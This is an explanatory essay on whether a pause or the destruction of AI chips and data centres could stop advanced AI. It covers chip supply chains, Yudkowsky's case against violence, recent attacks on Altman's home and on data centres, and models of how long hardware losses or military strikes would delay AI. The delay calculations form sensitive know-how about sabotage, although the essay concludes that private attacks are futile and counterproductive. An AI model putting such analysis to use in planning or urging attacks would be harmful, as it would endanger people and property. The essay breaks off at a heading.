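# Could a pause or the destruction of hardware stop advanced AI?

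## What does advanced AI depend on, and what would count as stopping it?

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. In 2026 they include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies, mostly in the United States, build them. Building and running them takes very large numbers of specialised chips. Several of these companies aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would escape human control and could kill everyone.

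In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree on a safe way to do it and the public strongly supports it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would impose such a prohibition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks human extinction is likely if AI development continues on its present course.

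Because advanced AI depends on chips, a cruder way to stop it might be to destroy or withhold enough hardware. It is commonly held that private individuals could not do this by damaging particular sites, and that only governments acting together could. Whether that is right depends on how AI uses its hardware and on what counts as stopping it.

### How developers make a frontier model

A model consists of numbers called weights, hundreds of billions to trillions of them according to Scher and colleagues. In training, a program feeds the model huge quantities of text, code and images, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages apply the same principle to narrower material, such as programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Engineers count the arithmetic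 in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. "Compute" means both the total number of these operations and the capacity of the chips that perform them.

Inference is running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to produce answers. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a popular service produces answers for around a billion people. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024 research and development took the larger share, and most of that went into experiments rather than final training runs. The big training run, which people usually picture when they talk about stopping AI, therefore takes up a fairly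 small part of a developer's compute. The share of inference appears to be growing, although Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that reliable figures over time are hard to obtain.

Within limits, a developer with fewer chips can train the same model by running them for longer. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rated peak of just under 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at low numerical precision. If a developer gets half of that in practice, 1,000 H100s need about 47 days and 10,000 need under five. (Adding chips shortens real runs by less than this, because the chips have to exchange results.) Sixteen H100s would need about eight years, so losing chips rules out a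 run only if nearly all of them are lost.

Chips that work together on one model normally sit together in a data centre, which powers and cools them. The largest AI data centres use as much power as small cities, and builders have taken some of them from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest one listed in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) could supply its computing hardware with about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Getting power is often the slowest step in building a data centre, and in some regions of the United States a grid connection takes years.

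The remaining inputs are data, algorithms and researchers. The data come from the web, licensed collections, paid human experts and, increasingly, other models. The algorithms are the training methods and the design of the model itself, and researchers carry much of the know-how about both in their heads. These inputs are harder to take away than chips. Copying a dataset, a training program or a set of finished weights costs almost nothing, and a published idea can't be withdrawn, whereas a factory has to make each chip.

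### Who makes the chips

Production has five main stages, and very few firms hold each of them.

Chip design is the least exclusive stage. Nvidia accounted for about 65.5% of the computing power that five leading designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google had about 22%, and AMD, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei shared the rest.

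The American designers leave fabrication, the making of the chips, to other companies. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates nearly all of the most advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic. It prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. For the finest patterns, it uses machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks right beside the logic and feeds it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce nearly all of it. Packaging then joins the logic and memory into one unit, and TSMC also does most of the packaging for leading AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that rising demand has put the whole supply chain under increasing strain.

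China offers a partial test of what happens when a country cannot get these parts freely. American export controls limit Huawei's access to foreign memory and the newest manufacturing processes, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Withholding hardware clearly limits production, but it has not stopped development. With a small fraction of the world's chips, Chinese developers released 30 notable models in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A notable model need not be a frontier model, so the comparison somewhat overstates China's position.

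### Where the chips are

Installed compute means all the AI chips in working order at a given time, measured by their total capacity. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. A chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains. The best available totals count chips delivered, so they include some that wait weeks or months for installation and any that owners have retired.

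On this measure, the world had bought about 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so the total in late 2026 must be much larger.

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts chips by owner, puts China's share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Smuggling may explain much of the difference, because the count by owner leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

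Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, or about 30% of all the chips sold by then. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes how much of the remainder serves other cloud customers or selects the posts and advertisements people see online. A government or company that wanted more chips for frontier training could therefore draw on many existing ones before buying more.

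The world's AI computing power is spread across many sites. Epoch AI counts AI buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and stand near each other, as a rule of thumb within ten kilometres. The largest such site in late March 2026 held about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.4% of the world's 20.2 million. The site estimate could easily be off by a factor of 1.3, which would put the share anywhere from 2.6% to 4.4%. Larger sites have followed, and Epoch AI projected that one would hold 1.1 million from July 2026. But the largest site's capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, so the largest site's share has probably stayed at a few per cent. In September 2026 Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites, which together held an estimated 44% of global AI compute, an average of half a per cent each. The rest was at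 sites that researchers using satellite images and building permits had not yet catalogued.

One country therefore holds nearly three quarters of the hardware, one company a quarter, and one site about a thirtieth. How concentrated AI hardware is depends on whether it is measured by country, company or site.

### Effective compute

Progress in AI depends on algorithmic efficiency as well as chips. As researchers find better methods, developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance.

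Suppose 1,000 chips take 100 days to train a model of a certain quality. Researchers then discover a method that reaches the same quality with half the calculations. The chips can now finish in 50 days, or run for the full 100 days and do what would have taken 2,000 chips under the old method. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date, here 1,000 × 2 = 2,000. If half the chips then disappear, effective compute falls to 500 × 2 = 1,000, the same as before the discovery.

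The formula is a simplification because researchers need chips to test new methods, so a severe loss of hardware would also slow the search for better algorithms. Still, Scher and colleagues expect models trained with a fixed amount of compute to become more capable over time, potentially much more, so their proposed treaty would restrict some kinds of research as well as chips.

### Four outcomes that people call stopping

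People often mean different things by "stopping AI". For example, they may have different outcomes in mind for a system that developers would otherwise finish in four years.

- A short delay moves the date and leaves the pace alone. If an accident costs the developers six months, they finish after four and a half years, and everything that follows comes six months late as well.

- A lasting slowdown lowers the pace itself. At half speed the four years become eight, and a system that was ten years off is now twenty years off. The gap keeps widening for as long as the cause persists.

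- A pause is an agreed or imposed stop, for a time, to the training of more capable models. It ends on a date or when some condition holds. A ten-year pause that began today would push the system back by up to ten years, and by less if chips or algorithms improved in the meantime.

- Relinquishment is the deliberate decision not to develop a technology that could be developed. It has no end date, and the system never arrives as long as everyone keeps to the decision.

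The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose is a pause, though it could last for decades and its critics might well experience it as permanent. It would end once developers could build superintelligence safely, and people could keep using present AI systems in the meantime. Pausing training and shutting down AI are different demands, and showing that one is feasible does little to show that the other is.

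The distinction matters most for sabotage, meaning unlawful damage to AI hardware or facilities by private persons. To prevent a catastrophe, sabotage would have to cause at least a lasting slowdown, or a delay that other people put to good use. If it delayed companies by a few months and they then continued on the same course, it would only postpone the catastrophe.

### Who would do the stopping

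Private individuals can campaign, refuse to work for AI companies, or break the law. Sabotage affects only the machines it damages, and even the largest site holds a few per cent of the total.

A company can stop its own training. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was probably the largest user of AI compute, with access to about 9% of the world's total. A cloud company could go further and refuse to rent out chips for frontier training, though its customers could look for another provider.

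A single state has authority over every company and data centre on its territory. For the United States, this includes most of the world's AI hardware. A state can also refuse to export chips or the machines that make them. It can act against hardware in other countries only through pressure or force, up to a military strike on another state's AI facilities.

States acting together could in principle extend a halt to chips everywhere and to the factories that make new ones. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to include all countries, because otherwise the less cautious ones would keep working towards superintelligence after the others had stopped.

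### Why removing the hardware looks as if it should work

There is a serious argument for intervening on hardware. No one has yet found a way to build a frontier model without thousands of AI chips. The chips are expensive. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at that rate the chips at the largest site of March 2026 would have cost more than $20 billion (a rough figure, since newer chips deliver more computing for the money). Replacements are hard to get because demand for AI chips exceeds supply. The buildings that house them are too large and use too much power to hide easily. Most existing chips are in one country, and making more depends on one company for lithography, one for most fabrication and three for memory.

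No other input to AI combines these properties. Ideas spread, data and weights can cross a border in an afternoon, and researchers can change employers. If an activity requires a costly, scarce physical object, taking that object away should end the activity. This argument fails only if something makes up for the missing chips. The possibilities are surviving chips, new chips that factories keep producing, better algorithms, and the response of companies and governments that still want the technology.

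## Why is an attack on one data centre, company or researcher thought unable to stop AI?

An attack on one data centre, company or researcher is usually thought unable to stop AI because somebody else would soon replace whatever the attacker removed. The fullest statement of this argument is *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. He published it on 13 April 2026, three days after a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Yudkowsky argues that expecting AI to cause human extinction gives nobody a reason to attack anyone, because an attack would not prevent extinction. He is replying to some opponents of AI regulation, who argue that anyone with this expectation must logically favour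 such attacks.

### The case that everything is replaceable

Yudkowsky first argues that a ban has to hold everywhere, because a superintelligence that escaped human control could kill people on the other side of the world as easily as those nearby. If Iceland alone allowed data centres, developers could build the fatal system there. For the same reason, people who drove an AI company out of their own city would be no safer. He made this point to the backers of a proposed national ban on new data centres, and they later added a provision against exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

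He also points out that Nvidia, worth about $4.5 trillion when he wrote, sells every chip it can make and still can't meet demand. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips that it would have bought. The argument is stronger than he claims, because chips are also rented. If OpenAI or Anthropic collapsed, the cloud companies that own the chips it used could rent them to somebody else. Destroyed chips can't be reused, though, and while supply is short, anyone who replaces them takes the replacements from another customer. How long the loss would delay AI depends mainly on how fast factories add new chips.

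Yudkowsky thinks that people are replaceable too. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, decided that the work was too dangerous and tried to shut the laboratory down, Google would replace him. If Google's founders closed its AI research, the researchers would take jobs at other companies. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. This supports Yudkowsky's main point, since most of the staff were ready to carry on the same work elsewhere. It also suggests that some executives are harder to replace than he allows, because the staff did not accept a replacement for Altman.

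AI progress also does not depend on knowledge that only one researcher has. Yudkowsky expects that if the person about to make the next discovery died, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. He gives no evidence for the interval, but at least one recent case fits it. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without disclosing most of the method. About four months later DeepSeek published R1, which did about as well in mathematics and programming.

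If the leading company vanished overnight, AI progress would be set back by roughly its lead over its nearest rival, which is a few months. Yudkowsky's last premise is that such a delay is worth very little. Preventing one coal-fired power station from being built leaves the world slightly cooler, and preventing ten does about ten times as much good. He thinks partial successes against superintelligence don't add up in this way. He writes that shutting down 5% of AI research would not mean 5% fewer deaths, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

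He adds that the delay would be less than 5%, because research does not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. Suppose superintelligence is four years away. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, losing 5% of them for the whole period would extend that to 4 / 0.95 = 4.21 years, a delay of two and a half months. If progress grew only with the square root of their number, the delay would be about five weeks. The square root is an illustration, since nobody knows the true relationship.

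This premise depends heavily on Yudkowsky's view that superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal if anyone built it soon. Someone who puts the risk at 20%, and expects it to fall as safety research matures, would gain a little from every month of delay, so for them the case against an attack has to rest partly on the harm it would cause.

### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs enough talent, determination and money in one place to do a particular task. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations, to act in a certain way. A unanimous strategy needs everyone to cooperate, so a single defector can defeat it.

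At the time he thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is much easier than changing world politics. He thought majoritarian strategies could sometimes work, given decades and some luck, and that unanimous ones were unworkable. Applying the same scheme to technology, he argued that a small group can speed up a technology it likes, but that slowing a dangerous one takes a majority and stopping it tends to take everyone.

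Under this scheme, attacking a laboratory is a local strategy, and no local strategy can stop AI. The scheme is an equal problem for the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky now wants. In 2008 he would have classed such a ban as a unanimous strategy, and therefore hopeless, because a single holdout could defeat it. He now relies on enforcement to solve this problem. If the most powerful states agree on a ban and are willing to impose it on the rest, a single holdout can no longer defeat it, and the strategy needs only a majority, though a very powerful one.

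### Lawful and private force

Yudkowsky acknowledges that a ban enforced by states is also a use of force. His organisation's draft treaty would gather AI chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and he wants states to be ready, as a last resort, to destroy an illegal data centre from the air. He distinguishes this from private violence by whether people can foresee the force and avoid it.

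In a state that works well, people who pay their taxes know that the police will not come for them. Only a few bodies (country, state, county and city) threaten force, and ordinary people can learn their rules. Yudkowsky grants that the rules may be unjust and that a bullet does the same damage whoever fires it, but people can still avoid being shot by following the rules. Following them would offer no such protection if any stranger might decide that someone deserved to be attacked. Under the law he proposes, Altman would have nothing new to fear unless he tried to build a superintelligence.

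Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay disputed the link between states and predictability. One pointed to the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought Charles I on the ground that he was the one violating established norms. The same commenter said modern states also use force capriciously, for instance when prosecutors choose whom to charge. These are fair points against a general defence of state power, but Yudkowsky limited his claim to well-functioning states.

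His argument about AI also doesn't need a general defence. A law backed by the major states can bind every developer at once, so each knows that its rivals must obey it too. Another reader suggested that the man who attacked Altman's home may have hoped to make executives afraid to continue. Fear works badly here because it doesn't assure a company that its rivals will also stop. A company that stopped because of threats would leave AI development to companies with better security or less cautious managers.

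### Would a short delay be enough?

Even if Yudkowsky is right that an attack can only delay AI, the delay might help supporters of a treaty. Negotiations take years, and anything that slows AI in the meantime might be useful if an agreement has a reasonable chance of success. This objection is harder to answer than the others because it accepts all of his premises about replaceability.

An attack helps the treaty's supporters only if it delays AI longer than it delays the treaty. If it sets AI back by a week and the treaty by a month, they end up three weeks worse off.

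An attack would probably do little to slow AI and would make a treaty to stop it harder to reach. A very successful cyberattack on a laboratory might delay it by a week, though that is a guess. A treaty depends on legislators, voters and foreign governments accepting that the people asking for it are entitled to be heard. With that legitimacy, campaigners can get a law passed, and officials can then close the laboratories that break it. Campaigners who attack first come into conflict with the people whose consent they need and damage the standing of everyone associated with them. The United States matters most, because a treaty without it would leave out most of the world's AI chips. An attack there would give American officials a reason to protect AI companies and distrust the people campaigning against them.

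Yudkowsky adds that some supporters of rapid AI development have been taunting their opponents for not turning violent. He infers that these supporters expect violence to help their side. The taunts are weak evidence of this, since people also taunt each other online without thinking about the consequences.

Nobody has measured how much an attack would damage diplomacy, so the reply to the objection is a judgement. That reply would look much less convincing if a small group could delay AI by years, but nothing about how AI hardware is spread out suggests that one could.

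### What research on violent campaigns has found

Yudkowsky also says that statistics favour nonviolent movements, especially in states with functioning police, but he names no study. The best-known study is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), in which Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. They counted a campaign as a success if it reached its stated goal and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They think this is mainly because far more people will join a strike or a march than will take up arms. Chenoweth found lower rates for the years after 2010, about a third for nonviolent campaigns and under a tenth for violent ones.

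In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms examined 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations. The groups achieved three of their 42 policy objectives, or 7%. Those that attacked civilians more often than military targets failed consistently. Abrahms thinks governments read attacks on civilians as a sign that the attackers want to destroy the whole society, and therefore see no point in making concessions.

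Neither study closely matches the AI case. Stephan and Chenoweth studied mass campaigns over who should govern a territory. Opponents of AI want a policy change, and those who have attacked people or property acted alone or in small groups. Selection also complicates the comparison, since a movement may take up arms because its cause was already close to hopeless. One of Yudkowsky's readers also worried that movements that win by violence play it down afterwards, and that academic journals are reluctant to publish findings that favour violence.

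Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) is a closer comparison because it deals with public opinion on a policy question in a democracy. Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%. To isolate the effect of violent protests in 1968, he used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to their politics. He estimated that the violence shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%, probably enough to decide the election.

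Other researchers have asked whether a movement's radical flank, its more extreme part, helps or harms its moderates. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Participants read about groups in the animal rights or climate movement. When one group used tactics such as property destruction, participants became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement, apparently because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison.

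Such an experiment records what people think shortly after reading a description, and real campaigns have gone differently. In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015), Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found that nonviolent campaigns did not generally benefit from an armed campaign alongside them. Fewer people took part when there was one, and campaigns with fewer participants were less likely to succeed.

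Commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader who had reviewed the research on protests gave an 80% probability that violent protests don't work, 90% that peaceful ones do, and only 40% that violent ones backfire. The gap between 80% and 40% seems right, because researchers have better evidence that violence usually fails to achieve its aims than that it harms the cause.

### Attacks and threats in 2025 and 2026

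Threats came before most of the attacks. The Soufan Center, a security research group, reported in *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) that online threats to sabotage AI data centres had proliferated over the previous year. It found hundreds of threatening posts, but these made up only a small fraction of the wider discussion, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*. Wired reported that in November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay inside after an alleged threat from a man who had been associated with the protest group StopAI.

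Two attacks took place within a week in April 2026. On 6 April someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of the city-county council in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The attacker left a note reading "No data centers". Five days earlier a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district, which he supported. Police had made no arrest by late October, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

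The attack on Altman's home followed on 10 April. The suspect, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly set fire to an exterior gate, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside. KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt and that the suspect was carrying a document about AI and "our impending extinction". The state charges include two counts of attempted murder and carry sentences from 19 years to life. He also faces federal firearms and explosives charges.

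The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, and his public defender blamed a mental health crisis, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). At a hearing in July, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

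Later incidents involved property. Prosecutors in Arizona have charged a 23-year-old man with five felonies, including arson, over an alleged attack in June on electrical equipment that served data centres. The damage came to $150,000, about the price of five H100 chips. He burned himself and called emergency services, according to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026). His trial is due to begin in March 2027. In September about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and another group of offices nearby suffered similar damage. Police questioned one woman and released her without conditions (Wilkins, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, 2026).

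Nobody died in these attacks, and no outlet has reported that any of them delayed an AI model. Altman was still running OpenAI in October. Lawful opposition has probably affected the industry far more. According to Wilkins, it had put about $130 billion of investment in American data centres at risk by mid-August, though the amount cancelled may be much smaller.

The US attorney in San Francisco promised to treat the attack on Altman's home as domestic terrorism. Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined the record of anti-AI violence. Exame reports that McCabe classed both April attacks as terrorism and saw a potential for more, but found no link between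 the attackers and no coordinated campaign.

The Counter Extremism Project also points out that two incidents do not amount to a movement. It warns governments against treating lawful opponents of data centres as extremists, partly because people who believe they can no longer protest peacefully may turn to violence. If governments make that mistake, peaceful campaigners will lose some of their freedom to protest because of the attacks.

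It is unclear how the attacks affected public support for restricting AI. Violence may repel fewer people than Yudkowsky assumes. After a gunman killed the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024, 41% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said in an Emerson College poll that the killing was at least somewhat acceptable, according to The Soufan Center. But young adults' tolerance of a killing does not imply support for a treaty among governments.

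The main campaign groups reject violence. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from technology, condemned the attack on Altman's home, according to FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*. StopAI, whose members have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices, describes its method as nonviolent civil disobedience.

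The suspect in the Altman case had used PauseAI's online forum. FOX LA reports that he was active there two years before the attack, while The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes a message from early December saying it was "time to actually act". A moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban, and PauseAI has since removed him. Yudkowsky thinks that a movement's leaders owe the public such measures, but that nobody can expect them to succeed with every disturbed person who joins. He refuses to stop saying that AI could kill everyone, because that would let anyone willing to commit violence decide what the rest of society may discuss.

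## How much delay would a loss of hardware cause?

How long a loss of chips would delay AI depends mainly on how fast factories make new ones. Recently, they have made enough to double the world's stock of AI chips about every nine months. At that pace, losing 5% of the chips would set the stock back less than three weeks. Even after a 90% loss, the stock two years later would be only about two months behind where it would otherwise have been. Losing the factories would do more lasting damage.

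### How fast the stock grows

Quarterly chip sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. According to Epoch AI, they grew about sixfold in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a doubling time of seven months, with a 90% interval of six to eight, from quarterly sales going back to 2022. The newer doubling time is probably longer because it leaves out the 2023 surge.

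Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI's evidence for this isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. Meanwhile, Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips (TPUs), shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI.

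These figures are mostly for new chips, but the delay depends on installed compute. The two grow at the same rate only when sales have grown steadily for some time. The world's installed compute tripled in 2025, so it doubled about every seven and a half months. Epoch AI's latest figure, published in November 2026, is 2.6-fold growth in a year, or a doubling in just under nine months. Nine months is therefore a reasonable doubling time for late 2026. A doubling time of six months, or fourfold growth a year, is faster than the world's total has grown, though OpenAI's compute grew about that fast in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

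With AI computing power doubling every nine months, 60% of the world's total is less than a year old and 84% is less than two years old. In the second quarter of 2022, Nvidia's sales of the A100, then its leading AI chip, were equivalent to about 71,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's data. Three years later, Nvidia was selling that much capacity every five days in B300 chips alone.

### From a loss to a delay

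Suppose the stock is S today and doubles every T months. After t months it will be S × 2^(t/T). Now suppose a fraction f of today's stock disappears, while the factories carry on exactly as planned. After t months the stock is

S × (2^(t/T) − f),

because the lost chips are still missing but all the later ones have arrived. The stock is back at today's level when the part in brackets equals 1, which happens after

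t = T × log₂(1 + f).

If the world's total capacity doubles every six months, replacing a 5% loss takes 6 × log₂(1.05) = 0.42 months, or about 13 days, and replacing a 90% loss takes 6 × log₂(1.9) = 5.6 months. If it doubles every nine months, those times rise to 19 days and 8.3 months. The largest site in March 2026 held about 3.4% of the world's total, which would take about 13 days to replace with a nine-month doubling time. Broadcom alone now ships that much capacity in about a month.

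Chips that companies were going to buy anyway would make up for the lost hardware, so no one would have to order replacements.

Returning to the old level is not the same as catching up, because without the loss the stock would have grown in the meantime. To find how far behind schedule it is after t months, one asks when the undisturbed stock would have been the same size. The answer is a lag of

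−T × log₂(1 − f × 2^(−t/T)).

| Doubling time | Share lost | Back at the old level after | Behind schedule after one year | Behind schedule after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | 13 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| 6 months | 50% | 3.5 months | 1.2 months | 8 days |
| 6 months | 90% | 5.6 months | 2.2 months | 0.5 months |
| 9 months | 5% | 19 days | 8 days | 3 days |
| 9 months | 50% | 5.3 months | 2.9 months | 1.1 months |
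| 9 months | 90% | 8.3 months | 5.7 months | 2.0 months |

The lag shrinks because the number of missing chips stays the same while the total keeps growing. If the stock doubles every nine months, a 90% loss immediately returns it to its level two and a half years earlier. Two years later, the stock without the loss would have been 6.3 times its original size, and the missing chips would have made up only 14% of it.

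This somewhat understates the harm to developers, who also lose the work that the missing chips would have done. If progress depends on the total number of calculations performed up to a given date, and we again assume a doubling time of nine months, a 90% loss leaves developers 5.2 months behind after one year and 3.9 months behind after two. This lag also shrinks over time, but more slowly.

Installation delays would reduce the loss, because an event that destroyed only working chips would spare those not yet installed. Epoch AI assumes as a reference case that a chip starts running about three months after its sale. On that assumption, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, and the remaining fifth would have survived such an event.

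The formula still holds if an attack destroys buildings along with the chips inside them, because most planned chips have planned data centres to go into. But a company that wanted to recover faster than the original schedule would need extra sites and electricity as well as extra chips.

A single company can also lose a much larger share of its chips than the world does. If a developer whose compute quadruples every year lost 40% of its chips, growth alone would restore its old level in about three months. Renting chips could shorten the delay. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents from its rival xAI. Epoch AI estimates that this data centre and part of a second site cost up to $15 billion a year. The hourly price of AI chips had already risen about 30% that year. The developer with the most money would probably recover quickly, and other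 renters who could no longer afford the chips would bear some of the delay.

### Losing the factories

All of these figures assume that chip production continues. If it stopped completely, the stock of chips would stop growing and fall another month behind schedule every month. New chips currently far outnumber worn-out ones, according to Epoch AI, but without production the stock would eventually shrink, since AI chips last only several years.

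A partial loss of production also causes a lasting delay. If output falls to half its expected level and then grows at the normal rate, doubling every nine months, the hardware stock is 4.7 months behind schedule after one year and 7.1 months behind after two. The delay eventually levels off at nine months, the time one doubling takes. If output fell to a tenth of its expected level, the delay would approach two and a half years.

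The delay that remains after a stoppage depends on how chip production restarts. If factories stand still for a year and then resume at their previous output, the whole schedule stays a year behind. If new factories have meanwhile been built elsewhere and output returns immediately to its original path, the world has lost a fixed number of chips and the gap shrinks over time, as before. Advanced factories take years to build and equip, so the first case seems closer to what would happen after serious damage.

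### A model of large-scale strikes

If a loss of hardware sets the stock of chips back six months, the delay to AI may be shorter, because developers may use the remaining chips better and their algorithms may keep improving.

 

In 2026, one researcher built a quantitative model to estimate how long military strikes on American or Chinese compute would delay AI itself. The calculation starts from the amount of effective compute needed to reach a given milestone. The milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and include an AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers and, beyond that, superintelligence.

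The researcher then estimates how much compute each country will have, taking the growth of the world's total from a published forecast and most of the split between and within countries from data on known computing clusters. China's share starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of a strike, because the researcher assumes that the United States will partly close off legal imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips. Another component, also from the AI Futures Project, links compute to algorithmic progress, so losing chips slows that progress too.

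A strike changes how much compute a country has over time, and the delay is the extra time the country then needs to reach the milestone. The researcher varied the share of national compute lost, whether chip production was lost too, whether the damage happened once or continued, and whether the government pooled the surviving chips. The scenarios fall into three classes.

- In minimal strikes, a country loses either existing chips or the supply of new ones. Losing 50% to 90% of existing chips has very little effect on the date of the milestone, for the same reason as in the table above. Losing production, with more than 90% of future chips gone for years, causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long. But this works well only many years before the milestone. Close to it, the country has already installed most of the chips it needs.

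- Medium strikes combine the two. The longest possible delay hardly increases, but strikes late in development remain effective for longer. A country that has lost most of its existing chips depends on new ones, so a shortage of new ones hurts it more.

- In maximal strikes the destruction never stops. The country loses 90% of its compute at the start and then 90% of whatever it adds each month. These strikes cause much longer delays, because each further cut matters more as the remaining compute approaches zero. Going from 90% destroyed to 95% halves what is left, just as going from nothing to 50% does.

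The researcher estimates an overall delay of roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years. Causing these delays would require a state to destroy several dozen sites in another country and risk war, which is far beyond the ability of any private group. Even then, a country determined to continue would eventually succeed.

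### Pooling the surviving chips

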